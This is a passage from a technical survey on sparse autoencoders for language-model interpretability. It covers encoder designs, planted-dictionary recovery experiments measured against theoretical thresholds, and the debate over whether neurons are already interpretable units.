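A network trained without the penalty amplifies large coefficients. In an example from Cowsik and colleagues with 512 features, each active 4.5% of the time, the trained network multiplied each coefficient by about 1.29 and subtracted about 0.18. On average, a coefficient of 0.62 stays the same, smaller ones shrink and larger ones grow. The subtraction suppresses interference, and the multiplication compensates for the amount subtracted.

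The remedies separate deciding whether a feature is active from estimating its size. A gated autoencoder uses a separate path for each task and applies the L1 penalty only to the path that decides whether the feature is active. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature and passes inputs above it through unchanged. Its L0 penalty has no useful gradient at the jump, so training uses an approximate one. TopK fixes the number of nonzeros, so it needs no penalty.

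Shi and colleagues report that gated autoencoders removed the overall bias in their main tests and, at many sites, needed about half as many active features as the L1 version for the same reconstruction quality. Most of this improvement came from better dictionary columns and only a small part from removing shrinkage, so correcting the coefficients of a finished L1 autoencoder would not have achieved it. Raters who did not know which autoencoder a feature came from found the two kinds comparably interpretable.

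TopK can instead leave many features that never become active, up to 90% of them in very large autoencoders. Initializing the encoder as $D^{\top}$ and adding a loss that trains inactive features on the remaining error reduced this share to 7% in an autoencoder with 16 million features trained on GPT-4.

### Variational autoencoders with adaptive sparsity

A variational autoencoder comes closer to Bayesian inference because training averages over codes drawn from the encoder's distribution. To keep it from using the same active coefficients for every input, Lu and colleagues developed VAEase, which gives the decoder $(1-s_i)z_i$ instead of the sampled coefficient $z_i$, where $s_i$ is the encoder's standard deviation for that coefficient. An unused coefficient has $s_i$ near one, so the decoder receives almost zero, while a coefficient that matters has $s_i$ near zero and passes through nearly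 unchanged.

In a test with three four-dimensional subspaces, the ordinary variational autoencoder used 13 coefficients for samples from each subspace, close to the total of 12 dimensions across all three. VAEase used five, four and four coefficients for samples from the three subspaces. The next table shows both models' results on 512-dimensional activations from a Pythia language model.

| Method | Reconstruction error | Active coefficients per sample |
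|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 46.2 | 38.2 |
| Logarithmic penalty | 45.1 | 58.2 |
| TopK | 45.1 | 30.0 |
| Ordinary variational autoencoder | 48.0 | 87.9 |
| VAEase | 39.5 | 22.5 |

VAEase had the lowest error and the fewest active coefficients. It has no penalty weight to tune, because training also fits the decoder's noise variance. Lu and colleagues proved that, as this variance goes to zero, the best solution uses the right number of coefficients for data on several low-dimensional surfaces. In a simplified problem with a known orthogonal dictionary, VAEase has a single minimum for each sample, up to signs, while an ordinary sparse autoencoder can have $2^M$ minima.

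VAEase still does not compute the Bayes-optimal estimate. Its prior on each coefficient is a standard Gaussian with no point mass at zero, and its encoder treats the coefficients as independent given the sample. The sparsity comes from the training objective and the factor $1-s_i$, not from a model of how often features are active.

### Encoders that repeat the denoising step

An unrolled encoder addresses the one-pass limit by building several steps of an iterative solver into the network. Nelson and colleagues used five steps of the form

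$$x^{t+1} = \mathrm{AbsTopK}\big(Sx^t + W(y-c)\big), \qquad x^0 = 0,$$

where $S$ is an additional trained matrix. With $W=D^{\top}$ and $S = I-D^{\top}D$, each step would add the correlations between the columns and the current residual to the code, and then keep the $k$ largest coefficients. The encoder can thus subtract what it has already explained. It has no Onsager term, so state evolution does not predict its error.

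They tested this encoder with 4,096 columns, 768-dimensional data and 40 nonzeros per sample. The synthetic dictionaries had either independent random columns or columns grouped in clusters. The real data came from Pythia-160M and DINOv2, a vision model. The table compares one step with five. Its last two columns give the average cosine similarity between matched dictionary columns from separate training runs.

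| Data | Error, one step | Error, five steps | Similarity, one step | Similarity, five steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, random columns | 0.318 | 0.001 | 0.933 | 0.999 |
| Synthetic, clustered columns | 0.319 | 0.040 | 0.843 | 0.932 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.179 | 0.148 | 0.858 | 0.797 |
| DINOv2 | 0.237 | 0.191 | 0.846 | 0.807 |

On the random synthetic dictionary, most of the one-step error came from the encoder. The dictionary columns from separate runs were similar, but the sets of active features overlapped by only 49% after matching. Keeping the learned dictionaries but computing the codes with a greedy solver raised the overlap to 91%.

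On real activations, the five-step encoder lowered reconstruction error but made separate runs agree less. Nelson and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of training the larger encoder. Another possible reason is that real activations do not follow a sparse linear model exactly, so a more flexible encoder can find several different dictionaries that fit about equally well. Better reconstruction did not always make the features more useful. When the researchers replaced Pythia's activations with reconstructions, the language model's loss was 3.91 with the five-step encoder and 3.97 with ordinary TopK. But the two encoders were about equally good at detecting known concepts, with accuracies of 0.908 and 0.909.

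## Where sparse autoencoder training falls relative to the thresholds

Researchers can test whether a sparse autoencoder finds the right dictionary by generating data from known columns and sparse codes, training the autoencoder on the data alone, and comparing the learned columns with the true ones. Plascencia ran this test with 256 features in 64 dimensions. No run recovered the dictionary, even though L1 minimization with the true dictionary should recover the codes easily in this setting and the data set has almost 900 times as many samples as the counting bound requires.

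### The planted experiment

The true columns are random directions. The nesting fraction is the share of feature pairs in which one feature can be active only when its partner is. When it is zero, each feature is active independently with probability 1/32, so a sample has about eight active features. Active features have coefficients between 1 and 2, and there is no noise. Plascencia trained autoencoders with a ReLU encoder and an L1 penalty on 262,144 samples, using ten combinations of the penalty λ, the number of learned columns and the nesting fraction, with 20 random starts for each. A run counted as a recovery if every true column had its own learned column with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95.

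None of the 200 runs met this criterion. The median true column had a cosine between 0.47 and 0.73 with its best match, depending on the settings, whereas random columns would give about 0.34. The codes were 10 to 28 times denser than the true ones, although the reconstructions were nearly perfect.

The thresholds assume independent features, so the runs without nesting are the fairest comparison. One of the ten combinations qualifies, with λ = 0.01 and 256 learned columns. Its median best cosine was 0.58, and its codes were 15 times too dense.

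Plascencia also ran a larger grid of 3,300 fits with ordinary minibatch training. Of these, 200 used no nesting, at least 256 learned columns, and penalties from 0.0001 to 0.01. None of those 200 recovered the dictionary either, and the best setting matched 4.6% of the features on average.

Short training and the unusual full-batch optimizer don't explain the failure, at least in the setting where half the pairs were nested. There, doubling the training time raised the median best cosine only from 0.727 to 0.729. Minibatch training reached 0.739 after about 60,000 steps and stayed there for another 140,000.

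### Its place on the phase diagram

The calculation below uses the formulas from earlier sections to compare Plascencia's non-nested runs with the asymptotic thresholds. Plascencia does not make this comparison. In those runs, α = 64/256 = 0.25, ρ = 0.031 and γ = 262,144/256 = 1,024.

| Condition | Required | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| L1 recovery with a known dictionary, signed codes | α above 0.145 | 0.25 |
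| L1 recovery with a known dictionary, non-negative codes | α above 0.120 | 0.25 |
| Counting bound for learning the dictionary | γ above 1.14 | 1,024 |
| Replica estimate for L0 dictionary learning | γ above about 90 | 1,024 |

The experiment meets all four conditions by a wide margin. At α = 0.25, the signed L1 threshold is about 17 active features out of 256, and very few samples have that many.

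Some of the thresholds' assumptions don't hold here. The formulas assume an infinitely large problem, and having only 256 features blurs the transitions. The dictionary-learning thresholds assume codes with both positive and negative entries, and neither covers the L1 penalty that Plascencia used. Most importantly, the thresholds describe exact minimizers or posterior means, and a trained autoencoder produces neither.

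### The encoder can make a wrong dictionary cheaper

A rough calculation suggests that, at these penalties, the true dictionary does not minimize the autoencoder's loss. Suppose the 256 columns of a wrong dictionary form 128 opposite pairs, $b$ and $-b$, spread evenly over the 64 dimensions. With the encoder $\mathrm{ReLU}(\tfrac12 D^{\top}y)$, this dictionary reconstructs every sample exactly. One column of each pair codes the positive part of $y$ along $b$, and the other codes the negative part. The coefficients add up to about 27 per sample, compared with 12 for the true codes.

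If an algorithm optimizes each sample's code separately, both dictionaries fit the data, and the true one has less than half the other's penalty. A one-pass encoder cannot compute the true codes exactly, so making its codes sparse adds reconstruction error.

In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) planted 3,072 features in 768 dimensions, which also gives α = 0.25, with 60 active features per sample. Their TopK autoencoder learned columns with an average cosine of 0.98 to the true ones but still left 18% of the variance unexplained, which gives a rough idea of the size of this error. Leaving the same share unexplained in Plascencia's data would add about 1.6 to the loss. At λ = 0.01, the loss would then be about 1.7 for the true columns with sparse codes and 0.27 for the opposite pairs. The true dictionary would have the lower loss only when λ reached about 0.1, ten times the largest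 value that Plascencia tried.

This estimate is not a proof. An encoder might use the true columns with denser codes and reach a lower total loss, and a larger penalty would change both totals. However, the learned codes are consistent with opposite pairs, which would make exactly half of the columns active. The measured share without nesting was 48%. Plascencia has released the trained weights, so one could check them directly for opposite columns.

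An early experiment in *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, an interim report from the AI safety company Conjecture, also suggests that the penalty weight matters. An L1 autoencoder recovered planted features at α = 0.5 when λ was between about 0.03 and 0.3. With smaller penalties it reconstructed the data well but learned the wrong features. The report's loss may be scaled differently from Plascencia's, so the values of λ are not directly comparable. A larger penalty did not always help in Plascencia's runs. With half the pairs nested and 256 learned columns, the match with the true columns was best at λ = 0.003 and worse at 0.01.

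### Testing the penalty without the encoder

The clearest test of the L1 penalty is to supply the true dictionary and solve the L1 problem for each sample. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) did this for up to 10,000 features in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*. The correlation between the true and estimated codes stayed at 0.95 or higher, so the penalty did not prevent recovery of the codes in these problems.

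The penalty can also work when the dictionary is unknown. With 100 features in 47 dimensions and ten active features per sample, Barin-Pacela and colleagues alternated between solving for the codes and updating the dictionary. The correlation with the true codes rose from about 0.5 to 0.98 once there were 1,000 samples, or ten per dictionary column. Autoencoders did not catch up even with more data. But at 5,000 features the alternating method failed too, and the columns it learned had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.25 with the true ones.

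Choi and colleagues made per-sample coding work at larger sizes with two additions. After the L1 step selects the active columns, their method refits the coefficients without the L1 penalty before updating the dictionary. It also penalizes columns that are active together and point in similar directions. The method recovered both the dictionary and the codes almost perfectly in all 16 synthetic settings, which had up to 12,288 features.

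Tests on language-model activations show that shrinkage can damage dictionary learning. On Pythia-160M, plain per-sample L1 coding left 9,767 of 12,288 columns permanently inactive. With refitting, no column was inactive, and the average cosine between matched columns from separate runs rose from 0.29 to 0.84. So the L1 penalty can select the right columns but still give the dictionary update biased coefficients.

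### Replacing the encoder after training

Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept the autoencoder's trained dictionary and recomputed only the codes. This did not meaningfully improve recovery, and they concluded that the bottleneck is the dictionary rather than the encoder. By contrast, when O'Neill and colleagues supplied the true dictionary, optimizing each code separately gave the best results.

Choi and colleagues' results show when recomputing helps. The table gives results for their L1 autoencoders with equally frequent features.

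| Planted features | Cosine with true columns | Code correlation, encoder | Code correlation, recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| 6,144 | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| 9,216 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| 12,288 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.17 |

The encoder causes most of the remaining error in the codes when the dictionary is right, but improving the codes helps little if the dictionary is wrong. Nelson and colleagues add that a learned dictionary may not determine sparse codes uniquely, for example if some of its columns are too similar.

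Testing whether the encoder caused the wrong dictionary requires replacing it during training, as Choi and colleagues did, rather than afterward. Their success suggests that the one-pass encoder is a large part of the problem, although their method also handles shrinkage and similar columns differently. No published experiment has yet removed only the encoder from Plascencia's setup, though Plascencia lists a comparison with exact coding as a next step.

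Evidence from real activations is mixed. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) cites an earlier study of Pythia-160M in which more careful inference made features more selective for chosen concepts. It also describes earlier autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B that choose columns one at a time and that reconstructed activations better than ordinary autoencoders but were worse at detecting known concepts with a few features.

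### Spurious minima

Training can also stop at a poor solution when the true dictionary has a lower loss. Tang, Saini and colleagues analyzed this possibility for several kinds of autoencoder in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025). As long as the set of features that activates each unit stays fixed, their approximate loss is convex in either the encoder or the decoder when the other is held fixed, but not in both together.

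The simplest example has two orthogonal features, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and two units, and keeps only the more active unit for each input. The first unit has encoder weights $(1,1)$ and decoder column $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, so it responds to both features and reconstructs their average. The second unit is never active. No small change to the encoder alone or the decoder alone can lower the loss, although one unit per feature would give zero error. The inactive unit receives no gradient that could make it useful, which helps explain why reinitializing such units can improve training.

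Tang and colleagues also show that some solutions reach zero loss without recovering any true feature. This is a different problem, because even a perfect optimizer could return one of these solutions.

The theory does not cover Plascencia's experiment because it leaves out the L1 penalty and assumes that each of $n$ features is active with probability at most $1/n$. Under that assumption, a sample has at most one active feature on average, whereas Plascencia's samples have eight. The experiment's 20 starts for each setting also reached final losses that agreed to three decimal places. Scattered local minima would usually give more varied losses, although many minima could be equally good.

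Starting the autoencoder at the true dictionary would be a more direct test. If the loss then fell while the columns moved away from it, the objective would be the problem. If the columns stayed in place at a lower loss than the random starts reach, spurious minima would be a better explanation.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) report that a small change in method determined whether planted features were recovered. They planted 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features. BatchTopK, which fixes only the average number of active features, found three with a cosine above 0.8. They suggest that TopK's stricter constraint leaves less room for alternative solutions. The result does not show whether BatchTopK failed to reach a better minimum or found a wrong dictionary that had a lower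 loss than the true one under its looser constraint.

### A wrong prior

An L1 penalty contains no information about the sizes of the nonzero coefficients. This alone cannot explain Plascencia's failure, because L1 minimization with the true dictionary also lacks this information and still succeeds above its threshold line.

Unequal feature frequencies are more damaging. In the phase diagrams, every feature has the same density, so a large γ guarantees many examples of each. In a second test by Korznikov and colleagues, the rarest features were active about once in 300,000 samples. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the other three designs recovered 7% to 9%, mostly the most frequent ones. In Choi and colleagues' most uneven setting with 3,072 features, the L1 autoencoder's average cosine fell from 0.98 to 0.33, while their own method still reached 0.94. In Plascencia's runs without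 nesting, all features had the same frequency, so this explanation does not apply.

### Where recovery succeeds

Other planted experiments on the same diagram show that the L1 line does not predict when a trained autoencoder will succeed. The lines in the table again come from the formula for signed codes.

| Experiment | α | Density | L1 line | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plascencia, L1 autoencoder, no nesting | 0.25 | 0.031 | 0.145 | Median best cosine 0.58 |
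| Choi and colleagues, L1 autoencoder | 0.25 | 0.020 | 0.102 | Average cosine 0.98 |
| Choi and colleagues, L1 autoencoder | 0.063 | 0.005 | 0.035 | Average cosine 0.37 |
| Korznikov and colleagues, TopK | 0.031 | 0.006 | 0.042 | 99.9% of features recovered |

The first three experiments lie well above the line, and only one of them succeeded. The codes in that experiment had 67 active features per sample, close to the true 60, but left a third of the variance unexplained. Plascencia's autoencoders reconstructed the data almost perfectly but had far too many active features. Good reconstruction can thus be a warning sign when a one-pass encoder cannot compute the true sparse codes.

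TopK autoencoders learned an accurate dictionary below the L1 threshold, where L1 minimization would not recover the codes exactly even with the true dictionary. A dictionary can be accurate even when individual codes are not, because errors in the codes partly average out over many samples.

### A language-model autoencoder

Korznikov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on the activations of Gemma-2-2B. The activations have 2,304 dimensions, and the dictionaries have 73,728 columns, so α = 0.031. Training used 500 million tokens, or about 6,800 per column. The researchers tried settings with an average of 80 to 320 active columns.

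Placing these autoencoders on the diagram requires assuming that the model has exactly 73,728 features and that the chosen active count is the true one.

| Active features per token | Density | L1 line | L0 estimate of γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.0011 | 0.010 | 9 |
| 160 | 0.0022 | 0.018 | 74 |
| 320 | 0.0043 | 0.032 | No finite value |

With 80 or 160 active features, α is well above the L1 line, and the number of tokens exceeds both the counting bound and the L0 estimate. With 320, α is almost exactly on the signed line but still above the non-negative line of 0.027. The missing L0 value is weak evidence of a real limit, because the L0 estimate is probably far too high. On these assumptions, neither the amount of data nor the L1 penalty would prevent recovery with 80 or 160 active features.

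### Why the language-model comparison is weaker

The true number of features and the true density are unknown. Researchers choose the dictionary's width and often its active count, so the calculation partly reflects those choices. If the model had twice as many features and 320 were active per token, α would be 0.016, below the signed L1 line of 0.018, and L1 minimization would fail even with the true dictionary.

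Some evidence points to a stable set of features. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) trained autoencoders of increasing width on two text-embedding models. About 70% of the features recovered with roughly 4,000 columns had matches in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 columns. According to their theory, this happens because larger dictionaries keep the common features and add rarer ones. But finding a feature repeatedly does not prove that the model uses it, and the results do not show how many features remain to be found.

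Real features also occur together, have very unequal frequencies and may not lie along single directions. Neighbouring tokens are related, so 500 million tokens contain less information than the same number of independent samples. Each of these differences from the random model could move the thresholds.

The true dictionary is unknown, and good scores on standard evaluations are weak evidence that an autoencoder's decoder columns are correct. Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders whose decoder columns had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting directions. These and other partly random versions nearly matched fully trained autoencoders on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on detecting concepts with a few features (0.69 against 0.72).

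Researchers also dispute whether a separate dictionary is needed. The usual argument for sparse autoencoders is that individual neurons mix unrelated concepts. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026), from the company Goodfire, argued that researchers had misread the evidence for this mixing and that most neurons are understandable. Its companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026), also from Goodfire, found neurons to be sparse, easy to describe and predictable. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) had already reported that neurons give as sparse a description as autoencoder features.

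If neurons are the right units, anyone with access to the model can read their values directly, without learning a dictionary. Whether their activity is sparse enough to count as a sparse code is also contested. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need per token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose about twentyfold. L1 minimization needs α above 0.5 at a density of 0.2, but α is only 0.25 if a layer has four times as many neurons as its output has dimensions. L1 minimization therefore could not recover activity this dense from such a layer's output, even with the neurons' output directions as a known dictionary.
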